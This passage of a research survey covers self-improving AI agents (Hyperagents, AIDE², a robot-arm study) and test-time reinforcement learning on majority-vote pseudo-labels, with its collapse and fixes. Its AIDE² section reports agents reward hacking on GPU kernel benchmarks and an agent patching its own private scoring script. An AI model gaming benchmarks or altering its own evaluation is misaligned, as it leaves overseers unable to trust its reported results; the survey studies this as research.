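The final tests played no part in the search. For paper review, they consisted of 100 other papers. For the robot, the agents had practised on rewards for walking forward and now had to write one for raising the robot's torso as high as possible. Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 rounds and reported median scores:

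| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Evolved hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| First meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The first agent scored 0.0 in paper review because it did not give its answers in the required form, so the evaluation program could not read them. A coin toss would match about half of the conference decisions, so a rise from about 0.5 to 0.710 better describes what the system learned about reviewing. A reviewer program designed by people scored 0.630.

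The two ablations need the same caution. A median of 0.0 over five runs means that at least three runs ended with no correct, readable answers. So when the first meta agent made every edit, most runs failed to fix the answer format in 100 rounds. The evolved hyperagents did significantly better, which shows that the meta agent had to change. But it had to change partly because it started out so poor, and its instruction did not tell it to study earlier results.

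The customised Darwin Gödel Machine is a stronger baseline, in which people rewrote the fixed step that proposes improvements to suit the new tasks. The hyperagents had higher medians on both tasks, but neither difference was statistically significant. For paper review, the 95% intervals were 0.590–0.750 for the hyperagents and 0.570–0.650 for the customised system. Letting the meta agent rewrite itself therefore did about as well as having people adapt the step that proposes improvements, without the human work.

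In the robot test, a reward that measures only torso height trains the robot to stand as tall as it can, which scores 0.348. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the customised system often got stuck on rewards that made it stand.

On Polyglot, the hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which people had designed for coding. Their score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. This was a slightly larger gain than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but the hyperagents started from a lower score.

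All these comparisons give each method the same number of rounds but do not control for computation. An evolved agent may call the model more often within its time limit, so some of its advantage could come from extra computation. *Dalek* (2026) cites a study in which automatic harness evolution did not consistently beat simply using more computation on each task when both had the same feedback and budget.

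### What the meta agents changed about themselves

The evolved meta agents wrote programs to record scores across versions, summarise recent failures and store notes for later rounds. In one run, version 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many good ones. Version 64 was better balanced and judged 61% correctly. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent recorded that an earlier edit had over-corrected, then added explicit grounds for rejection to the next version.

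Another meta agent learned to check whether the task agent was giving nearly the same answer every time. One version of the reviewer accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time. After the check flagged this and the meta agent corrected it, accuracy rose to 63%. Some meta agents also began to plan around the number of rounds left, making large changes early and cautious ones near the end.

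In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The rule initially chose at random, and the newest version in the archive controlled it. In all five runs, the hyperagents soon adopted a known method that favours high scorers but also gives a bonus to versions with few children. The average score on the two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the rewritable rule and 0.532 with the rule people had designed. None of these differences was significant. The experiment shows that agents can rewrite this part of the search, but not that they improve on the human version.

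### Improvement@k and the transfer to mathematics grading

To separate progress in the meta agent from progress in the task agent, Zhang and colleagues defined a new measure:

improvement@*k* = test score of the best of *k* new task agents − test score of the starting task agent

The meta agent produces the *k* new task agents one after another and does not change itself during the test. The researchers pick the one with the highest score on separate validation tasks. If the starting agent scores 0.20 and the chosen one scores 0.45, improvement@*k* is 0.25.

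They used this measure to test whether meta agents evolved on paper review and robot rewards could improve an agent for a different job, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems. The agent had to give each solution one of four grades, matching the grade human experts had given.

From each of the five earlier runs, the researchers chose one hyperagent by the progress of its descendants. For every descendant, they took the gain in score over the chosen agent and multiplied it by 0.6 for each generation between them, then averaged the results. Suppose an agent scores 0.50, its two children score 0.60 and 0.50, and its only grandchild scores 0.70. Its growth score is

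(0.10 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.36) / 3 = 0.044

The discount favours agents whose descendants improve quickly. It uses only scores from the earlier tasks, so mathematics grading did not affect the choice.

Each chosen hyperagent then had 50 attempts. To find out which half mattered, the researchers also transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately:

| Transferred part | Improvement@50 in each run | Median |
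|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

All five transferred meta agents did far better than the original one on a kind of task that was not used to develop them. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine had a median improvement of 0.0 in the same test. This is good evidence that a system can improve its meta agent by rewriting it, and that the improvement extends beyond the original tasks.

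The size of the effect is less informative, since the starting grader again scored 0.0 because of a formatting failure, whereas choosing among the four grades at random would score about 0.25. A meta agent that had learned only to read error reports and fix the output format would look much better than the original.

Another test started from ProofAutoGrader, a working human-designed grader. A transferred meta agent, now free to keep changing itself, worked on the grader for 200 rounds and raised its test score from 0.670 to 0.700. Accuracy on the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the search, rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. These gains are much smaller, but they come from better grading.

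The advantage of a transferred hyperagent also seems to shrink with time. When both versions could keep rewriting their meta agents for 200 rounds, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached a median of 0.640 and runs that began with the original reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. The inherited meta agent helped the system early on, but there is little sign that it raised the level the system could eventually reach.

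Improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds in all of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues suspect the fixed tasks and evaluation caused this. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) gives the same explanation for stalled self-improvement. Some researchers now let the evaluators evolve along with the agents.

### AIDE² and its two scores

Srikanth and colleagues used two nested loops in AIDE², their system for rewriting the harness of a research agent. In the inner loop, the research agent improves a program, such as one that trains a model to make predictions. After each attempt, it sees a public score, which it can use to decide what to try next. When it has spent a fixed amount of money on the task, it submits one solution.

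The system then scores that solution on data the agent has never seen. This is the private score. If *P*ᵢ is the private score on task *i*, averaged over several attempts, the agent's grade on *T* tasks is

*g* = (*P*₁ + … + *P*ₜ) / *T*

where the last term is the score on the final task. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the research agent's code. The system keeps the rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far.

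The private score protects against rewrites that fit the public score too closely. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a system that relied on that score would have accepted some of them. The equal budgets prevent an agent from winning by spending more money, although it can still win by making each step cheaper and taking more steps.

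In the main run, however, the agent in the outer loop never changed. AIDE-human, a research agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years, proposed every rewrite. It used Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote used Gemini 3 Flash. No accepted rewrite changed how the next one was produced, so by the standard of *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* the main run was ordinary harness improvement. But AIDE-human and the agents it rewrote share a basic design, so a rewritten agent from this run can take over the outer loop in a recursive test.

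### Seven accepted rewrites

In the eight-day main run, the system accepted seven of AIDE-human's 99 proposals, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The average across the three runs, 4.3, is about what luck alone would produce, so the number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of progress.

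Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that had no influence on the run. ALE-Bench contains programming contests with no perfect answer, MLE-Bench contains machine learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains problems from machine learning research. In the WeatherBench 2 task, agents improve a physics-based weather model, a kind of work absent from the selection tasks. Higher scores are better on all four:

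| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 15.0% | 0.262 |
| Version 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 19.7% | 0.798 |
| Version 85 (final) | 1,790 | 0.722 | 19.9% | 0.793 |
| AIDE-human | 1,511 | 0.708 | 19.6% | 0.404 |

Both rewritten agents clearly improved on the starting agent. The final agent was well ahead of AIDE-human on ALE-Bench, but its lead on FML-Bench was much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The large lead on WeatherBench 2 comes from one task with three runs per agent, although both rewritten agents found the same kind of solution in every run.

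The most important edits concerned search and memory. The starting agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final agent switches among five strategies and regularly tries a different one on its best solution. The final agent also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times smaller. Another accepted edit penalises solutions with suspiciously high scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the benchmark runs, it had never changed which solution the agent submitted.

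### Less reward hacking and a repaired scoring script

The outer loop selects agents by their scores, so it might have favoured agents that exploit flaws in the scoring. Srikanth and colleagues looked for this on tasks unlike those used for selection. They had agents write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Each agent saw how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into programs that train GPT-2 or one of two image models and measured the speed again.

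A case counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2% faster on its own but either kept less than half of that speed-up during training or crashed. For example, a kernel that ran three times as fast on its own but no faster during training would count. The reward-hacking rate across 38 combinations of kernel and training program was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for version 47 and 32% for the final agent, compared with 39% for AIDE-human.

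These percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 cases for the three versions, so the final agent had three fewer cases than AIDE-human. The definition is also based on results rather than intentions, so it counts honest attempts that failed in a real program. Part of the fall may be due to a simple edit in the final agent, which reminds the model in every coding prompt that hidden data will determine its score and that it should prefer solutions that work generally. The researchers did not test which edits caused the change.

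The final agent also repaired part of its own evaluation. On one task, a single failed test case made the private scoring script crash on every case, so the agent added a small patch to keep one failure from affecting the rest. Srikanth and colleagues stress that the agent fixed the fault instead of exploiting it.

The repair is reassuring about this agent, but the design is less reassuring because code the agent wrote could affect how the private score worked. The same access might have allowed a harmful change. Some of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 could also come from work that the script failed to score before it was repaired. The four outside benchmarks avoid this problem.

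### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues' ignition test for recursive improvement tests whether a rewritten agent drives the outer loop better than the agent that produced it. They ran two groups of three runs, each lasting another 50 steps. In all six runs, the agent to be improved was version 47, the best agent after 50 steps of the main run. Version 47 did the rewriting in one group, and AIDE-human did it in the other.

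The average final grades were 0.780 with version 47 in the outer loop and 0.782 with AIDE-human. Version 47 approached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human. However, Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive, and a larger test would have cost too much.

Three runs per group are usually too few to settle such a question. Even if every run with version 47 had beaten every run with AIDE-human, that would happen by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three. Both groups also finished close to the main run's final grade of 0.778, so there may have been too little room for improvement for a difference to show.

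### A controlled test on a robot arm

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) sets a stricter standard for recursive improvement in robots. Researchers should apply the old and new improvement methods to the same starting system, with the same experience and budget, and compare the resulting systems. Yang and Xu (2026) came close to meeting this standard with a simulated robot arm in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, although each of their runs gathered its own experience.

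A frozen language model controls the arm, and the system can change only text. It can rewrite the rules and measured facts that the model reads while working. It can also rewrite the method, the instructions for turning failures into better rules. People fixed the models, tasks, checks on new text, acceptance rules and a limit of 14 model requests per task.

In the first attempt, the system filled the method with operating instructions for this robot, and none of its three rewrites beat the original. Yang and Xu then added a check that rejected any method mentioning the robot's tools, parts or movements. In the second attempt, the system accepted one rewrite, whose rules passed 112 of 144 trials, compared with 83 for the original method. But the original, worded almost the same way, had passed 117 in the first attempt, so an unlucky run for the original may have made the rewrite look better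 than it was.

The researchers therefore ran both methods three more times from the same starting rules. They tested the results on two sets of 99 trials, built from sequences of skills that the system had never practised:

| Method | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42, 82, 42 | 33, 72, 33 |
| Rewritten | 79, 84, 66 | 81, 75, 58 |

The rewritten method produced better rules in all three runs, while the original did in only one. The rewritten method was mainly more reliable, since the original's best run was about as good as the rewritten method's runs. Chance alone would produce differences this large 15% of the time on the first set and 10% on the second. The rewritten method also failed a safety criterion that Yang and Xu had set in advance, because the arm touched the table in two trials with its rules and in none with the original's.

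### Comparing the tests of recursive improvement

The results of the transfer test in *Hyperagents* and the ignition test seem to conflict, but a system could easily pass the first and fail the second because their baselines are so different. Zhang and colleagues compared an evolved meta agent with its own crude ancestor, while Srikanth and colleagues compared a rewritten agent with the product of two years of engineering.

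Each experiment lacks the comparison that the other one made. The ignition test never put AIDE²'s starting agent in the outer loop, so it cannot show whether version 47 had become a better improver than that agent. In the transfer test, no meta agent had good general instructions written by people, such as "read the results, find the most common failure and repair it". A few sentences of that kind might have closed much of the gap.

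The transfer test shows that a system can turn a poor improver into a competent one, and that the new skill carries over to another kind of task. It is stronger evidence than the ablations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the researchers froze the meta agents and measured how well they could improve an agent separately from how well they could do the task. Neither the transfer test nor the ignition test shows that self-rewriting produces better improvers than people can design.

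Self-accelerating progress would require a series of improvers, each better than the last, with gains that keep growing under equal budgets. Neither test covers such a series. The closest evidence is the 200-round comparison in *Hyperagents*, in which the systems with a better starting improver got ahead early but finished at about the same level as the others.

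## Experiments in which models train on their own majority answers

The systems in the last two sections rewrote code or instructions without changing the model's weights. A model can also change its weights by training on its own answers, without being given the correct ones. The best-known method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), treats the model's most common answer to a problem as the right one. It has raised scores on many benchmarks, but it also rewards wrong answers when they are the most common. Long training on many problems tends to end in collapse, a lasting fall in accuracy while the model's own reward keeps rising.

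### How TTRL works

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the method in April 2025. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the same questions it has to answer, which come without solutions. One round on one problem goes like this:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, choosing its words partly at random.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
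3. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training program adjusts the weights with GRPO, the update rule described earlier, using 32 of the 64 solutions.

The next round starts from the new weights, so the vote may come out differently.

People choose the problems, write the program that extracts answers and the voting rule, and set the number of rounds. Training directly changes only the weights, but the pseudo-labels depend on them, so the standard of success shifts as the model trains, whereas the hidden tests of a coding benchmark stay fixed.

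Suppose that 28 of the 64 solutions give the leading answer. The average reward is 28/64 = 0.4375. The standard form of GRPO, which Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) write out in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, subtracts this average from each reward and also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Here, that is √(0.4375 × 0.5625) ≈ 0.496, so the advantages are

majority answer: (1 − 0.4375) / 0.496 ≈ +1.13

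any other answer: (0 − 0.4375) / 0.496 ≈ −0.88

The update makes the 28 majority solutions more probable and the other 36 less probable. The advantages are the same if 14 of the 32 solutions used for training are majority solutions.

### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the leading answer is wrong, the correct answer has only 4 votes, and the remaining 32 votes are split among other wrong answers.

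| Solutions | Reward from the vote | Correct reward | Advantage from the vote | Correct advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 with the leading wrong answer | 1 | 0 | +1.13 | −0.26 |
| 4 with the true answer | 0 | 1 | −0.88 | +3.87 |
| 32 with other wrong answers | 0 | 0 | −0.88 | −0.26 |

Half of the 64 rewards are correct even though the pseudo-label is wrong, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". The share of correct rewards is even higher when a weak model's answers are widely scattered. When Zuo and colleagues began training a 7-billion-weight model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the majority answer was correct on 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The untrained model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its answers.

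Zuo and colleagues offer this as a reason why TTRL works on hard problems, but the share of correct rewards overstates how well the vote guides training. A weak model gives mostly wrong answers, and a reward of 0 for a wrong answer is correct whatever the pseudo-label is. In the example, the four correct solutions become less probable, and only wrong ones become more probable. The correlation between the two columns of advantages, counting each solution once, is −0.23, so the vote pushes the model slightly away from the correct answer.

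A majority answer is less reliable when its lead over the other answers is small. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small model answered each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 64 times. Very frequent answers were mostly right and rare ones mostly wrong. Moderately frequent answers could be right or wrong, and they were a major source of false rewards.

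### What TTRL achieved

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark. These are the scores of two of the models before and after training:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% → 40.2% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% → 68.1% | 23.3% → 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% → 83.4% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% → 27.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

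Current models score far higher, so these numbers are useful only as evidence about the method. The slight fall on GPQA is not surprising, because the Qwen model started only about four points above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Its majority answers therefore contained little information.

After training, a smaller Qwen model's average score on AMC was over 20 points higher than the score of its initial majority answers, so it had learned more than to repeat those answers consistently. The model votes again after each update, so the pseudo-labels can improve as it does. Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the true answers to MATH-500, the same problems used to test it. TTRL came close to the resulting score, which serves as a practical ceiling.

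The models trained on the benchmark questions, so these scores do not measure performance on unseen questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports how well TTRL transfers between benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 32.7% on MATH-500 before training, 73.0% after training on MATH-500, and 65.5% after training only on AIME 2024. Training only on AIME 2024 therefore produced about four-fifths of the gain that training on MATH-500 did.

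The transfer supports TTRL, but it also suggests that the model learned something quite general from a few problems, perhaps to finish its solutions and state the answer clearly. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average length of its solutions fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so some of the untrained model's solutions may have failed only because they were cut off.

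TTRL also failed when the batch size was unsuitable or sampling had too little randomness. In those runs, the model's answers on AIME 2024 stayed scattered throughout training. Gains shrank as problems got harder. When Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-weight model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. They attribute the smaller gains to the model's lack of prior knowledge, and note that TTRL has no way to choose problems of suitable difficulty. The test-time curricula in the next section try to provide one.

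### The sharpening theorem

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses what a majority-vote reward does to a model's answers. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check.

Let *p* be the probability that the model gives the current majority answer to a problem, and *q* the probability after training. The expected reward is *q*. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength β. The best *q* is therefore the one that maximises

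*q* − β[*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))]

where the part in square brackets measures the distance between the new model and the old one. At the maximum, a small change in *q* makes no difference to the total, which gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *e*^(1/β) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Training thus multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant. Solving for *q* gives the new share:

*q* = *p e*^(1/β) / (*p e*^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

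The true answer appears nowhere in this formula, so the majority share grows in the same way whether the majority is right or wrong.

With β = 1, the leading answer in the earlier example rises from 43.75% of the votes to 67.9%. If each round penalizes only the distance from the previous round's model, the odds multiply again each time, and the share reaches 85.2% after two rounds and 94.0% after three. By then the true answer has fallen from 6.25% to 0.7%. Real training takes only a small step towards the best *q* in each round, so the shares change more slowly, but in the same direction.

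According to He and colleagues' theorem, the majority answer's share eventually approaches 100% if that answer never changes and every update raises its share. The first condition rules out the most useful thing TTRL could do, which is to replace a wrong majority answer with a right one.

Such replacements seem rare when a model trains on a single problem. He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 problems one at a time, using a related method that rewards confident text instead of agreement with the majority answer. The model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

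Training on one problem can still change the answers to others. The researchers picked six problems on which the solution with the highest reward was usually wrong and trained the model on each separately. Its answers to two problems outside the training set changed from wrong to right. A benchmark score can therefore rise even if, on the trained problems, the model only learns to give the answers it already favored more often.

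### Rise, collapse and the number of problems

He and colleagues next trained the same small model on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority votes and once with rewards based on the true answers. For a while, the majority-vote version scored as well as the other or better on three competition benchmarks. Then its scores fell, although its majority-vote reward continued to rise.

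Nearly every setting tried for randomness, batch size, penalties and number of solutions per problem ended in decline. Even a combination of the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems. Four other rewards based on the model's own confidence also failed, some in different ways. Rewarding the total probability of a solution produced very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token produced repetition.

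In runs of 600 updates each, training stayed stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Extra repetition does not explain the collapse, because the model saw each problem about 600 times in the set of 32 but only about 38 times in the set of 512. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. By their measure, training on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far from its starting point as training on 32 did.

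The most extreme test used 32 problems on which the initial majority answer was wrong and had over 40% of the votes. After 100 updates, every pseudo-label was wrong. The model did not collapse, and its scores on two competition benchmarks still went up, which correct pseudo-labels can't explain.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of set size. Some weights influence the answers to all problems, for example by making a particular number more likely everywhere. With *N* problems, each supplies only 1/*N* of the training signal, so each settles on its own answer more slowly. The shared weights receive the signal from all the problems, so a small shared bias has more time to grow before the answers settle. The model may eventually give the same answer to every problem, which earns a perfect majority-vote reward.

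In Ding's simplified version, every problem has two possible answers and the model votes with three samples. Simulations put the critical number of problems at about

*N* = 2.6 / (λ²*G*)

where λ is the strength of the shared influence and *G* is a quantity that shrinks as the starting model becomes more confident. If the model initially gives its preferred answers 62% of the time, *G* is about 0.51. The critical number is then about 500 for λ = 0.1 and 125 for λ = 0.2. A model that starts out confident enough never collapses in this theory, however many problems it trains on.

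Ding also tested the idea on a small neural network, where removing the shared influence prevented collapse entirely and restoring it brought collapse back. This supports the mechanism, but the theory is not yet practical for forecasting collapse, because predictions calculated from the untrained network were right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse.

He and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the Model Collapse Step, which is the update at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The measurement took less than a fifth as many tokens as ordinary training of all seven models, so it could help researchers choose a model to train. The training it involves needs no true answers, but calculating the share of correct rewards,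 as the definition requires, does need them, although He and colleagues describe the measure as needing none.

### Placebo rewards

If a model can improve when all its pseudo-labels are wrong, it might also improve with rewards that contain no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments with such rewards, which serve as controls. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

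One explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already trained on the benchmark problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Qwen's developers acknowledged possible contamination because the training and validation parts of the MATH dataset are very similar. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model has already memorised many answers but rarely presents them in the required format. Random rewards can help it learn the format, which sharply raises its score. Random rewards brought no meaningful gain on newly generated ten-step arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised.

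Another explanation involves clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one update can change the probability of each token. Some researchers think this limit favours habits the model already has, such as solving problems in the style of code, even if the rewards are random. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation*, such training mainly changes how varied the model's output is. Others argue that the bias from clipping is too small to teach anything and that the strength of the starting model matters more, since some models outside the Qwen family also gained. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules, so *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open.

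The input can also matter more than the reward. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a 2026 paper on random-reward training, replaced the mathematics problems with meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction can prompt useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

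These experiments weaken the case that TTRL's largest gains came from the information in the votes. Zuo and colleagues mainly compared each trained model with its untrained version, which does not separate the effect of the vote from the effect of training with any reward. Their largest gains also came from Qwen mathematics models, which improved substantially on the same benchmark when trained with placebo rewards. The 15-point gain of Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 is better evidence for the vote, because random rewards barely improved Llama models. A stronger test would be to train three copies of the same model on the same new problems, one with majority-vote rewards, one with random rewards and one with true rewards.

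### Tracking each problem

An average score can hide what happens to individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500 during TTRL. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably. They learned to solve only 0.7% that they could not solve before, and they got worse on 21.6%.

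On MATH-500, a Llama model with three billion weights got worse on 53.8% of the problems, but its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because the gains on other problems outweighed the losses. The count of degraded problems therefore overstates the harm. Still, the gains were uneven, and problems that got worse rarely recovered.

The warning sign in this study is the flip rate, the share of recent updates at which a problem's majority answer changed. It rises early, while several answers are still common, and falls as the model settles on one. On problems where the model settles on a wrong answer, the correct answer often wins some of the early votes and then disappears. The flip rate can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, and it falls before the test score does.

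The researchers' remedy, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes based on these signs:

- It reduces the reward while a problem's majority answer keeps changing.
- During that period, it also gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
- Once a disputed problem has settled on one answer, it skips some of the updates for that problem.

With TTRL-Guard, the share of degraded problems for the Llama model fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 24.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 15.6% under ordinary TTRL, a difference of two or three problems out of 30. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 42.3% to 45.5%. TTRL-Guard protects a minority answer only if it has enough votes. In the example with 64 solutions, an answer needs 16 votes for the extra reward, so the true answer, with 4 votes, would not receive it.

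### Weighting answers and updates by reliability

In *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Huang and Li (2026) reward each answer roughly in proportion to its share of the votes, instead of rewarding only the majority answer. They also add a bonus for rare answers that the model wrote with confidence, and drop the rarest answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this raised the score on AIME 2024 from TTRL's 15.8% to 19.8%, and on GPQA from 26.1% to 28.5%. The untrained model scored 27.8% on GPQA, so most of the gain there made up for the drop that TTRL had caused.

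Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* why more votes can't solve the problem. A vote can go wrong because a small sample happens to favour the wrong answer, or because the model gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. More samples help only in the first case. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The right answer wins the vote about 20% of the time with 17 samples, but only about 5% of the time with 65.

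Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, therefore aims only to limit the damage from unlucky votes. It trains the model on pairs of solutions, making the one with the chosen answer more probable relative to the one with a different answer. When the vote is close, it gives more weight to pairs in which the model already ranks the solution with the chosen answer higher, which keeps the update small. It also stores the model's solutions to a problem once they all agree. If a later vote favours a different answer, it trains on the stored solutions instead.

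The researchers tested five models on six benchmarks. They reported each model's score at the end of training rather than its best score, so a late collapse counted against a method. PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Of those 24, it did better in 18 and tied in four, and every method collapsed in the other two.

PC-Dr.DPO helped most on the largest benchmark, a set of 1,351 mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 53.6% there without either method, 46.0% with TTRL and 64.7% with PC-Dr.DPO. The drop with TTRL fits He and colleagues' finding that large problem sets are the most dangerous, although two of the stronger models improved on the same questions with ordinary TTRL. If a model confidently prefers a wrong answer, PC-Dr.DPO will still treat the model as reliable, so correcting the error takes evidence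 from outside the model.

### Checking answers with tools

Liao and colleagues propose T³RL, which uses programs as evidence when counting TTRL's votes. A separate language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets more than one vote, usually five. The rest of TTRL stays the same.

In the example with 28 votes for a wrong answer and 4 for the true one, verifying all four correct solutions would raise the true answer to 20 votes, which is still too few to win. Six verified solutions would be enough, provided that no wrong solution passed the check. Giving verified solutions even more weight is risky because the checker makes mistakes. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, its judgements were correct only 73.2% of the time, and results got worse when the researchers counted only verified solutions.

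T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons across five models and three benchmarks. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 15.8% with TTRL and 20.8% with T³RL. The same model gained only 1.6 points on MATH-500. Liao and colleagues argue that the improvement comes from checking answers, not from knowledge supplied by the separate model that checks them. But when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B checked its own answers, it reached only 16.7% on AIME, so most of its gain depended on the separate checker. Two other models kept most of their gains when they checked their own answers.

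The clearest result came from logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The model solved 52.1% of them before training, 48.6% after TTRL, and 78.5% after T³RL, which used a logic solver to check the answers. A reliable tool can therefore correct a misleading majority if the task has something it can check. A very weak checker made the pseudo-labels less stable than those from an ordinary vote.

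### Buying a few true labels

For tasks without such a tool, people can supply some of the answers. Wang, Lu and colleagues first used the true answers in a diagnostic experiment to remove every problem with a wrong pseudo-label from training. Performance stayed stable, which is strong evidence that wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse.

The CARE method can request true answers for up to 20% of the problems. A small classifier estimates how likely each majority answer is to be right, based on signals such as the spread of the votes, the length of the solutions and the model's internal state. CARE trains the model on the majority answers that look most reliable. For the other problems, another classifier estimates how much a true answer would change the model's update. CARE requests true answers for the problems where the expected change is largest and leaves the rest out of training. Both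 classifiers learn from the true answers CARE has received.

The measure of change is the distance between the advantages from the vote and those from the true answer. For *k* solutions, it is

gap = √[(*A*₁ − *Ã*₁)² + … + (*A*ₖ − *Ã*ₖ)²]

where *A* is the correct advantage and *Ã* the advantage from the vote. A correct pseudo-label has a gap of zero. In the example with 28 wrong votes and 4 right ones, the gap is about 12.5, and the largest possible value for 64 solutions is 16. A true answer to that problem would be well worth buying.

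The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on about 17,000 problems and tested them on six other mathematics benchmarks. These are the average scores:

| Training | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| TTRL, no true answers | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true answers, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true answers, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
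| All true answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE closed 88% of the gap between TTRL and training with all the true answers for the largest model, and 55% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Obtaining the same number of answers at random brought almost no benefit.
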